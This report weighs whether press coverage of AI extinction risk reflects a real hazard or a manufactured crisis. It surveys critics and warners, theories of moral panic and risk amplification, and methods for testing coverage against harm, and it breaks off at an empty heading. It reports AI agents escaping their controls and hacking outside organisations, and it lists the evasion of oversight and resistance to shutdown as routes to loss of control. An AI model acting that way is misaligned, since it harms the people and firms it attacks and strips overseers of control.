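# Does media coverage of advanced AI report a real hazard or manufacture a crisis?

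## What the dispute is about

Since 2023, news organisations have regularly carried warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Some of these warnings come from eminent scientists, and some from people who work for the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some people think the press is reporting a real hazard, meaning something that could cause harm whether or not anyone reports it. Others think it is creating a sense of crisis, meaning a widely shared belief that a danger is grave, near and in need of urgent action, and that most of this belief would fade if the headlines stopped.

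In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on the two positions. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the threat is real. The technology critic Paris Marx replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that readers should not treat the industry as a trustworthy narrator.

### The claim that the hazard is real

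People who think the hazard is real can make their case without relying on press reports, which is its main strength. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, had escaped their controls and hacked outside organisations. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* uses these admissions to argue for fear and aggressive regulation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

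Prominent scientists agree with her about the direction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he believes the technology carries a significant risk of human extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Reporters did not have to invent the fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and many others had been giving its writers similar warnings for years.

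All this is better evidence of sincere fear among experts than of the size of the danger. Cotra had studied the incident closely, which gives her judgment some weight, but nobody has a way to measure whether an AI takeover is half complete.

### The claim that the press manufactures the crisis

Critics who think the coverage manufactures a crisis usually begin with the industry that supplies the story. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) writes that the industry talked the press into spreading doomsday claims with almost no basis in reality. He argues that these claims benefit the companies by making their software look more capable than it is, making lawmakers more receptive to protectionist rules, giving executives some distance from their own bad choices, and drawing public attention away from duller harms.

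The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that decades of stories about rebellious machines have prepared audiences to believe the industry, and that interviewers assume whoever builds the technology must know best. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. He may be right, but the argument would apply as much to an executive's reassurances as to an engineer's fears.

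In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public discussion of technology for two decades, looks beyond the companies and traces the warnings to two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism. The first grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and the second directs charity by calculating the good it does. She writes that a few very rich donors funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and that reporters who quote the warnings seldom mention this funding. She also points to readers' demand for bad news. A Guardian writer disclosed in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones.

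In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares AI companies' alarming reports to a hypothetical glossy paper from Ford, warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed. He means to show that the reports are absurd. But if Ford did publish such a paper, newspapers would be right to report it, and someone should inspect the trucks.

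These critics do not all accuse the same people, and their interests differ. An essay from the venture capital firm a16z describes the fear of AI as a moral panic, meaning alarm out of proportion to the threat, like the earlier fears of electric light and the car. As an investor in AI, a16z has as much reason to play down the danger as Bode says developers have to exaggerate it.

To show that the press is manufacturing a crisis, a critic needs to establish that public alarm exceeds the hazard and that the press produces the excess. Evidence of poor reporting is not enough. Bode argues forcefully that alarm about extinction is excessive. Yet he also grants, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), that automated hacking has reached a frightening new speed and scale, and he calls that part of the fear "broadly authentic".

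### Views in between

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has held a middle position for years. In June 2023 he urged caution about the speed of AI development but told the news agency AFP that the existential threat might be "overblown" (*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, The Star, 2023). Marcus (2026) makes much the same case, less patiently, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He argues that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. In his account, each warning makes the technology look more powerful, so investors put in billions, which concentrates power in a few companies. He does not say how he knows what investors would have done without the warnings.

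Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, shares Marcus's distrust of extinction forecasts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the money. Politicians have responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. If the warnings are marketing, he writes, they are "a massive failure". He thinks the fear inside the companies is genuine, and he notes that speaking out can make a whistleblower's career but that this doesn't make the warning false.

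Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can express real alarm and also advertise a product, whether or not the speaker intends it. That seems right. A seller's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that the danger is absent.

### Frontier AI, loss of control and existential risk

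Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary the next.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In this debate, the phrase usually refers to a permanent loss. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), systems would first need to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause such a loss. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent but rates the risk from current models as low, TechSpot reports. He worries about superintelligence, AI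 far beyond human ability, which might emerge once AI systems can improve themselves.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived under it, but not a disaster that killed millions if humanity recovered.

Other reports cover present harms, such as biased decisions, job losses, fraud and the power that data centres consume. Journalists can find and count the victims, and courts can assign blame. AI has never caused an extinction, so a warning of one must rest on argument, expert judgement and smaller incidents that may or may not be evidence of that risk. Some dangers fall between present harms and extinction. For example, a terrorist might use AI to help build a biological weapon, which would not require the AI to escape anyone's control. Marcus has proposed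 that people ask about "P(dystopia)" as well as "P(doom)", the insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, the dystopia that worries him is one in which governments use AI surveillance to stay in power.

Several critics say that extinction stories crowd out stories about other AI harms. Natasha Lennard (2026) makes this argument about data centres and weapons in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. This claim about attention could be false, because a reader frightened by an extinction story may start to notice fraud rather than forget about it.

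### Three questions in place of one

The question of whether the danger is real or manufactured combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the hazard exists, how large and near it is, and whether media coverage matches it.

People disagree less about whether the hazard exists than the tone of the dispute suggests. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, and they judged that anyone attempting it would face severe constraints. They still wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out", as the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports. This only weakly affirms that the hazard is real. For a firmer answer either way,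 researchers need independent indicators, which are measures of the hazard produced without using news reports.

People disagree far more about how large and how near the hazard is. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two forecasts from 2023. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The other forecast, from a study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts, was 0.38 per cent for extinction by the end of this century. The forecasts cover different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but adjusting for the dates is unlikely to close so wide a gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the spread suggests that the forecasters are "clueless" and that we can learn little about the world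 from their numbers. Hinton has himself offered 10 to 20 per cent, and he told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess.

Analysts normally measure a risk by multiplying the loss by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction comes to some 30 million expected deaths, and a 10 per cent chance to 800 million. Either would place AI among the gravest hazards. Sceptics would therefore do better to question whether the percentages mean anything, since even the lower one is alarming if it does.

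Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take that view in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these imagined futures, only judge how plausible they are, and they found many bold claims with little support. The criticism is fair for this scattered literature, in which some papers define dangerous AI as AI that becomes conscious. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so the review does not cover what the incidents of 2026 add to the evidence.

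Whether coverage matches the hazard is a question about journalism, and one can often answer part of it without knowing how dangerous AI is. For example, the headline of an Irish Times column gives a 10 per cent chance of death for all by 2030, and the text attributes the forecast to one Anthropic researcher, Hubinger. His figure was for the next ten years. The end-of-decade date came from a colleague who had just resigned, and his post gave no percentage for it. The column combined the two men's claims, which is a mistake whatever AI turns out to do. Conversely, a reporter who writes that many AI researchers fear extinction may describe their beliefs accurately even if the beliefs are wrong.

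In this report, disproportion means a mismatch between the attention or fear a danger receives and the best independent estimate of that danger. The attention or fear can be too high or too low. Familiar hazards show that disproportion varies independently of how serious the hazard is.

| | Coverage in proportion | Coverage out of proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Grave hazard | A hurricane heads for a city, and local news covers little else for two days | Road crashes kill people every day, and most of them get a paragraph or nothing |
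| Slight hazard | A shop recalls a toaster with a faulty switch, and the notice runs on an inside page | A shark bites one swimmer, and the beach makes headlines for a week |

Calling the hazard "real" is a claim about the rows of this table, and calling the crisis "manufactured" is mostly a claim about the columns. Both claims can be true of AI, because the hazard might be grave even if the reporting gets its date, cause or odds wrong. Both can also be false. Some critics make two complaints. Ball, for example, thinks that extinction gets far more coverage than it deserves and that the industry's growing power gets too little, which puts extinction in the cell with the shark and the industry's power in the cell with the road crashes.

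### Public attention from 2014 to 2026

The argument predates today's chatbots. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea of machines escaping human control to a wide readership. The same year, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat".

Mass coverage came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of powerful AI systems for six months. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. That May the Center for AI Safety asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, in a one-sentence statement signed by Hinton and the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. A week later a newsletter ran a sceptical letter titled *Existential Risk?*,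 with the subtitle "I Don't Get It!" In June TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament.

Attention was uneven after that. In an essay written in 2025 or later, Weiss-Blatt observed that the mood had shifted over the previous year from threat towards opportunity. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sold very well but had a mixed reception. Marcus considered it a useful call to take AI risk seriously, but thought its argument failed at the step where the machines kill everyone. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, followed by the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, brought the subject back to the front pages. Fortune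 (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023.

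## What theories of social problems and moral panic predict

For more than fifty years, sociologists have studied waves of attention like those of 2023 and 2026, mostly in cases of drugs, crime, disease and pollution. They try to explain why the public becomes alarmed about one danger and ignores another. Some of their terms are now used in the argument about AI, usually without the conditions that sociologists attach to them. For example, a16z calls the fear of AI a moral panic. Sociologists' theories also make predictions, but a prediction can help to show that a crisis is manufactured only if a real hazard would have produced something different.

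### Social problems as claims-making

The American sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in *Social Problems as Collective Behavior* (1971) that a condition becomes a social problem only when a society defines it as one, and that many harmful conditions never get that far. He rejected the common assumption that public concern follows once enough people notice a harmful condition. In his account the process has five stages: the problem emerges, it gains enough legitimacy for respectable people to discuss it, people mobilise and fight over what to do, officials settle on a plan, and the plan changes as others carry it out.

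Spector and Kitsuse (1973), in *Social Problems*, went further and defined a social problem as the process in which groups assert grievances and make claims about a "putative" condition, meaning one the groups say exists. They too described stages. A group complains loudly enough to start a controversy, and an official body takes up the complaint. The group then returns, unhappy with how officials handled it, and finally gives up on them and builds its own institutions. Their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977) turned the definition into a research programme that sociologists call constructionism. Constructionists study claims-making, the work by which people get a condition recognised as a public problem, and leave the study of the condition itself to others.

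A constructionist study of AI risk would trace who drafted the open letters of 2023, who funded the organisations behind them and how reporters found the people they quoted. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's account of the donors behind AI safety groups comes close to this. Such a study can show that a warning had organisers and money. But having organisers is no reason to think a warning false, since the warnings about smoking and asbestos had them too.

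By Spector and Kitsuse's definition, a condition that nobody complains about is not a social problem, however cruel it is. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) recount in *Moral Panics* that the Japanese army forced women, mainly Chinese and Korean, into prostitution for its soldiers in the 1930s and 1940s, and that the Japanese government denied it. The women were suffering before anybody campaigned about it. Spector and Kitsuse could agree, since they used "social problem" to mean the campaign. It is a mistake to conclude that a danger is unreal because the problem is socially constructed, since by their definition every social problem is.

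### The assumption that the condition stayed the same

Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch made the best-known objection to constructionism in *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985). They accused constructionists of treating other people's claims as something to explain and their own claims about the world as plain fact. The title compares this selective doubt to drawing electoral boundaries so that one's own side wins.

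In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism*, Woolgar (2022) sets out the reasoning that he and a co-author attacked. A constructionist observes that the public response to something changed over several years, and claims that the thing itself did not. If so, the thing cannot explain the new response, and the explanation must lie in interests, campaigns and other social forces. Marijuana was a standard example, because attitudes to it had shifted while the drug had supposedly stayed the same.

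The argument is valid, but its second step is a claim about pharmacology, and sociologists who make it have rarely done pharmacological research. In a note, Woolgar mentions claims that marijuana has become stronger since the 1970s. An increase in strength since then cannot explain an earlier shift in attitudes, but the claims show that someone has to check whether the condition stayed the same.

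Anyone who calls the AI crisis manufactured relies on the same reasoning. Coverage of AI's dangers multiplied after 2022. If the hazard was the same before and after, something else produced the extra coverage, most obviously the press, the industry or the donors. But AI systems changed enormously in those years, so the critic has to show that the hazard stayed the same, or at least grew much less than the alarm did, and no study of newspapers can show that. People who are certain that the hazard is grave can make the same mistake if they attribute all scepticism to the sceptics' investments and overlook that the evidence may also give people reason to doubt.

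Sociologists have disagreed about how to answer the objection. *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes the alternative to this lopsided approach as treating every party's claims as putative. Woolgar thinks that sociologists can't avoid doubting selectively. He recommends "strident agnosticism", a refusal to accept any side's definition of a problem. He expects the complaint that this does nothing about real-world problems, and replies that conventional sociology hasn't solved any either. He may be right, but a government that must decide whether to regulate AI can't remain agnostic for long.

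The sociologist Joel Best proposed a compromise in *But Seriously Folks* (1993). He accepted that sociologists should study claims-making but argued that they may also compare the claims with the best available information about the condition. Of the three versions, only Best's can help answer whether a crisis is manufactured, because the other two rule out the question.

### Competition for a place in the news

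Blumer's stages follow one problem at a time. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Hilgartner and Bosk instead treat public attention as a scarce resource for which many problems compete. They call the press, the courts, legislatures and other places where people discuss public problems "arenas". Each arena has limited space, which they call its "carrying capacity". A newspaper, for example, has only so many pages, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings.

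Space is limited, so problems must compete for it, as must different versions of the same problem, such as AI as a threat to jobs and AI as a threat to the species. Editors and officials choose among them and favour drama and novelty. A problem that succeeds in one arena has a better chance in the others, since a front-page story may lead to a hearing, which reporters will then cover. This feedback can make a problem grow very fast. Growth stops when the arenas are full, when a rival problem looks more dramatic, or when audiences tire of the repetition. People who want to keep the problem in the news then have to find something new and dramatic to say about it, so it tends to return in waves, each time with a somewhat different definition.

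Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the model of this competition as a three-level hierarchy. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists work to keep attention on them, and most remain on the margins.

None of these steps depends on how much harm a problem does. Even a grave hazard must be dramatic to get into the news. In the United States, scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988, although the greenhouse effect had existed long before then. The model predicts both a sudden burst of coverage and its disappearance a few months later for any problem dramatic enough to reach the front page, so neither is evidence about the hazard.

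The model gives some support to critics such as Ball and Lennard, who complain that extinction stories displace stories about other harms from AI. If space is fixed, a story that gains coverage must displace another. But the model does not imply that the displaced story will be about AI. Feedback between arenas could even help other AI stories, while a story about housing disappears. Space is also less fixed than it was in 1988. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which applied the model to blogs, found that they offered more capacity than the older arenas and gave outsiders a better chance to be heard. However, only a few blogs became recognised arenas, and bloggers still had to compete for the attention of the mainstream press.

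Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, noticed that theories of this kind, whether they describe stages or arenas, mainly explain a first, brief burst of coverage and offer much less on problems that stay in the news for years. Warnings about AI have been in the news, on and off, since 2023. That is longer than one would expect from a simple burst and decline, but it fits Hilgartner and Bosk's successive waves fairly well.

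Two further theories concern how coverage affects its audience. In the first, agenda-setting, the amount of coverage an issue gets influences how important the public thinks it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly. A correlation in one town could not show whether the coverage or the voters' concerns came first, but many later researchers took up the idea.

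Agenda-setting concerns attention rather than belief. *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"* (2015), a handbook chapter, points out that a person may be convinced that global warming is harmful and caused by humans yet rarely think about it. More coverage of AI might therefore make people rank the danger as more important without changing how likely they think it is.

Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a certain reading of it seems natural. In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman wrote that a frame typically defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. A reporter could present an AI agent's break-in at another company as a burglary, an industrial accident or an early sign of rebellion. The facts might be the same in all three stories, but the first suggests a prosecution, the second an inspection and the third a halt to development.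 Reporters have to frame real dangers as well as false ones, so finding a frame in a story doesn't show that the reporter made up the danger.

### Moral panic and its five criteria

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the phrase "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to the mods and rockers, two youth groups who fought at seaside resorts in 1964. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) quotes his definition, in which people come to see "a condition, episode, person or group" as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Sometimes people forget the panic, and sometimes it leaves lasting changes in law. Cohen called the people who take the blame "folk devils". He thought they stood for deeper anxieties that had little to do with anything they had done.

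Stuart Hall and colleagues used the idea in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), on the British alarm about mugging. They spoke of moral panic when the media stress sudden increases and novelty beyond what "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain", in a passage that Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, quotes. Goode and Ben-Yehuda then supplied a checklist in the first edition of *Moral Panics* (1994), which Garland calls the standard text. It has five criteria, all of which the University of Wisconsin-Parkside Library lists in a guide for students:

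- Concern: an event or reported conduct makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those they hold responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and fairly unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the threat, for instance the number of people involved or the damage they do.
- Volatility: the panic appears suddenly and disappears suddenly.

The reaction to a real hazard can show concern, hostility, consensus and volatility, which are four of the five criteria for a moral panic. Suppose a chemical company poisons a town's water. The residents are frightened and furious with the managers, nearly all of them agree about it, and the story leaves the front pages soon after the water runs clean. The residents meet all four criteria, and they are right. If somebody called this a moral panic, they could only answer by pointing to the poison to deny the fifth criterion,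 disproportion, which is the only one that compares the reaction with the danger.

Hostility does separate moral panics from some other alarms. *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) points out that an earthquake normally has no folk devil. But many real hazards have culprits, as the poisoned town does, so hostility shows only that people blame somebody. AI is unusual because some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that would be to blame for any harm.

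Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that the threat behind a disproportionate panic may be real. Methamphetamine is a harmful drug, but they think the press exaggerated the harm with stories of "instant addiction". They also describe early twentieth-century American newspaper stories about Asian conspirators who kidnapped young women into prostitution. Congress passed a law against the traffic in 1910, but by their account nobody found a case of it. So proof that alarm about AI is a moral panic would not show whether AI is more like methamphetamine or the reported kidnappings.

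One of the book's examples combines a real event with excessive alarm. After the mutilated body of a small girl was found in Los Angeles in November 1949, the press and broadcasters covered the hunt for the suspect, Fred Stroble, and retold similar crimes from as much as 25 years earlier. Reports to the police of men molesting girls suddenly increased. Between 1937 and 1950, after similar campaigns, a dozen states and the District of Columbia passed "sexual psychopath" laws. The criminologist Edwin Sutherland found no place where the fear or the law coincided with an increase in sex crimes.

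A researcher who had measured the hazard by the number of reports to the police would have seen it rise while the newspapers were running their stories, and might have concluded that the papers were right. Testing a claim of panic therefore requires a measure of the hazard that news coverage can't push up.

The term "moral panic" has also spread through the press. Hier cites a count by the sociologist Alan Hunt, who found 11 uses in a database of British national newspapers for 1989 and 89 for 1993. Other scholars argued in the 1990s that journalists, politicians and businesses had begun to aim for panic because it sold papers and products. Michael Serazio's point that a warning about AI can double as an advertisement is a recent version of this idea. But once the phrase is in everyday use, a writer can use it to dismiss an alarm without comparing the alarm with anything.

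### Disproportion when the danger is uncertain

The most serious criticism of moral panic theory is that nobody can measure disproportion, on which much of the theory depends. Goode answers this with the example of the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called the drug the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam war. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. A 1967 study in Science reported that LSD damaged chromosomes. Other researchers refuted the study in detail in 1971, but the refutation got far less attention.

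Goode measures the disproportion in the 1960s fear of LSD by comparing LSD with alcohol. Alcohol also caused delusions and harmed unborn children, yet it caused nothing like the same outrage. When two hazards do similar harm and one is feared far more, something other than harm must explain the difference. Goode also points out that some of his critics contradict themselves by saying both that nobody can compare fear with danger and that the fear of LSD was a reasonable response to the danger. But a critic can give up the second claim and keep the first.

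Goode also lists clues that suggest a panic: stories of atrocities turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, activists attach their own causes to the alarm, politicians propose to suspend constitutional rights, and words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "unprecedented" become common. The clues about language are weak because such words can be accurate. Influenza was an epidemic in 1918, and some events are unprecedented. False stories are much better evidence because a reporter can check them, though some are not found to be false until years after the alarm.

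Most research on moral panic concerns harms that have already happened. In *Moral Panic Analysis*, Critcher (2008) names seven main areas where scholars have applied the idea, including AIDS, drugs, immigration and street crime. AIDS shows that such a list can include a deadly disease. Researchers can count cases of all of these, at least in principle.

Sheldon Ungar argued in *Moral Panic versus the Risk Society* (2001) that newer anxieties, about nuclear, chemical, environmental and medical risks, differ from classic moral panics. The possible harm is large and may not appear for decades, and scientists disagree about it, so there is no agreed level of danger to compare with the public's fear. In a classic moral panic, the authorities direct hostility at people with little power. Arguments over technological risk instead involve many rival groups, and governments and companies are often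 among the accused.

AI fits Ungar's description closely. A critic who calls the fear of extinction disproportionate needs an estimate of the danger, and the forecasts made in 2023 are too far apart to supply one. Without a better estimate, the critic is saying little more than "I think the danger is small". Anyone who calls the fear proportionate has the same problem. Ungar's argument still does not excuse factual errors, such as the wrong date the Irish Times column gave for Hubinger's forecast.

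Ungar made a second criticism, which Hier reports and partly accepts. Researchers rarely have direct evidence that the public is panicking, such as boycotts or vigilante groups, so they use media coverage or new laws as a substitute. But journalists and legislators are not the public, and frightening stories may not alarm readers. A researcher can't show that the press produced a sense of crisis by using media coverage as both the supposed cause and the evidence of public alarm.

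### How alarm grows

Two theories describe in more detail how a society's reaction to a hazard can become much larger or smaller than the harm. The first is the social amplification of risk, from the 1988 paper of that name by the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues. They wanted to explain why the public sometimes worries greatly about hazards that experts consider minor and ignores others that experts consider serious.

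Their framework begins with an event, or a report about a hazard, that sends out a signal. Scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners and friends pass it on. The paper calls them "stations", by analogy with radio. Each station selects part of the message and interprets it. The volume of information, disputes between experts and dramatic presentation can strengthen the signal. Members of the public then make sense of what they hear with the help of rules of thumb, their values and the people around them, and respond, perhaps by refusing to buy a product or joining a protest. Their response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust of officials. These effects may spread to other companies or whole technologies, and can become new signals.

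The stations can also weaken a signal, which the paper calls attenuation. This makes the framework fairer than moral panic theory, because it allows for too little alarm as well as too much. But it has the same difficulty with uncertain dangers, because we can't say that a station has amplified a signal without knowing how strong the signal should have been.

The paper also explains why a small accident may reasonably cause a large reaction. Some events have what it calls signal value, meaning they suggest that a hazard is less well understood or controlled than people had thought. If a new kind of reactor leaks and hurts nobody, the leak may still be evidence that later reactors of that kind will be less safe than expected. Similarly, little damage from an escaped AI agent would not by itself make the reaction to its escape excessive.

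The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the second mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cascade starts when somebody expresses alarm, often about a vivid case. The case is easy to remember, so more people think the danger is likely. Others, who know little about the danger, take the spread of the belief as evidence that it is true. Still others have doubts but keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming ignorant or callous. All this talk makes the danger even easier to call to mind, and eventually politicians feel they must act. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set off cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

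In a cascade, many people hold the belief but few have any evidence of their own for it. If a thousand people are afraid because they all read the same article, their fear is about as much evidence of danger as the article alone. Likewise, a long list of experts who have signed a warning is strong evidence if each studied the question separately, but weaker than it seems if most signed because of the names already on it. Kuran and Sunstein mainly worry that cascades make governments spend heavily on minor risks, but they accept that a cascade can also bring a neglected danger to public notice. Reassurance can spread the same way, when people repeat that there is nothing to fear because everyone sensible seems to think so.

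### Predictions for a real and an unreal hazard

These theories predict mostly the same news coverage whether or not the hazard is real. Campaigns, waves of coverage, drama, frames and rising public concern would appear in both cases, so finding them all in coverage of AI does not show that anyone manufactured the crisis. The predictions differ only where a theory compares coverage or public belief with something outside the news.

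| Theory | If the hazard is grave | If the hazard is slight or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims-making | Groups campaign, and officials may take up their complaint | The same |
| Public arenas | Coverage rises with dramatic events and fades when rivals or boredom displace it, even if the harm continues | Coverage rises and fades in the same way |
| Agenda-setting | People rank the issue higher as coverage grows | The same |
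| Framing | The chosen frame makes some causes and remedies seem natural | The same |
| Moral panic | Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility may all appear, and the alarm may match the hazard or still exceed it | The same four may appear, and the alarm exceeds the hazard |
| Social amplification | The public may react too little or too much, and serious harm can continue unnoticed | A strong reaction costs more than the hazard itself, unless the event was a reasonable warning sign |
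| Availability cascade | The belief spreads by repetition, and people who check it separately find support for it | The belief spreads by repetition, and people who check it separately find little to support it |

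## How coverage can be tested against a hazard

To show that coverage is out of proportion to a danger, researchers must measure both. Media researchers have been trying to do this for more than fifty years, mostly with crime, disease, earthquakes and plane crashes, because police forces, hospitals and seismologists count these independently of news coverage. They can compare the trend in coverage with the trend in harm, compare each danger's share of the news with its share of deaths, or check whether a sudden wave of stories followed a rise in events. They can also trace stories back to the people who supplied them, which is the easiest of these tests to apply to a disaster that has never happened because it doesn't require a count of events.

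### Comparing trends

G. Ray Funkhouser compared American news magazines' coverage of the issues of the 1960s with official statistics and opinion polls. His main paper on the results, *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), challenged the assumption that the media give a useful picture of what is going on. His *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973) added that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved attention when they got it. Bad timing is a separate fault from giving an issue too much or too little space, since an issue may get as much coverage as it deserves over ten years but get nearly all of it in two years when it deserved less.

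The polls make this design more useful than a simple comparison of news with statistics, because they let a researcher see whether public concern follows coverage or conditions. This works only when coverage and conditions diverge, since the public could be responding to either while they move together.

Crime coverage and crime rates diverged in the United States in the 1990s. In 1994, for the first time in the history of American polling, people named crime most often as the country's most important problem. In *Creating a Crime Wave*, Loo compared polls, news coverage and crime statistics, and concluded that an unprecedented wave of crime news had changed public opinion while crime was falling. This comparison rules out rising crime as the explanation. It is less effective at ruling out the influence of politicians, who were arguing over a large crime bill that year and could have alarmed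 reporters and the public at the same time.

Press coverage of plane crashes can be compared with accident records over many years. *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, by van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues, reports that from 1991 to 2015 the number of aviation incidents fell while the press gave them a growing share of its attention. According to PsyPost's *Analysis of aviation incidents shows how news develops a life*, the data were 3,463,885 articles in Dutch newspapers, 9,443 of them about crashes, and the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

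The records counted incidents, which vary greatly in severity. In July 2014 a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine and killed nearly 200 Dutch people. Dutch newspapers were right to give it more coverage than a typical incident. But one crash near the end of the period can't explain an increase in coverage that PsyPost describes as steady. The number of flights also grew over those years, so the risk to each passenger fell faster than the number of incidents, which widens the gap between coverage and risk.

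Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises but not in the number* (2024) describes how the media researcher Stefan Geiß and his colleagues compared crises with the language of the news. They identified more than 1,000 crisis events that had led to major news waves, including government crises, epidemics and disasters. Crises had become somewhat more frequent and tended to come in clusters, but the use of crisis rhetoric had grown much more. The list is not independent of the press, because it includes only events that caused news waves. This probably makes the difference between the growth in rhetoric and the growth in crises look smaller than it was. If reporters had become more excitable, minor events would have caused waves and joined the list, so the number of crises would have appeared to grow faster than it did.

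A trend test is only as reliable as its statistics. *Violent crime increasing*, an article in The American Prospect, explains why two US agencies kept disagreeing about violent crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed people in the same way every year and almost always found that violent crime was steady or falling. The FBI relied on records from local police departments, which produced them slightly differently each year, and its less reliable reports got far more attention. A critic's conclusion about whether newspapers exaggerated violent crime could therefore have depended on which agency's figures the critic used.

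The people who keep the records may have an interest in the result of a test that uses them. *The impact of a crime wave*, a paper in the Law & Society Review, notes that the police can suppress reported crime fairly easily, even though they can hardly suppress crime itself. An AI company is in a similar position if it alone holds the logs of what its systems did and decides which entries count as incidents.

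### Comparing shares

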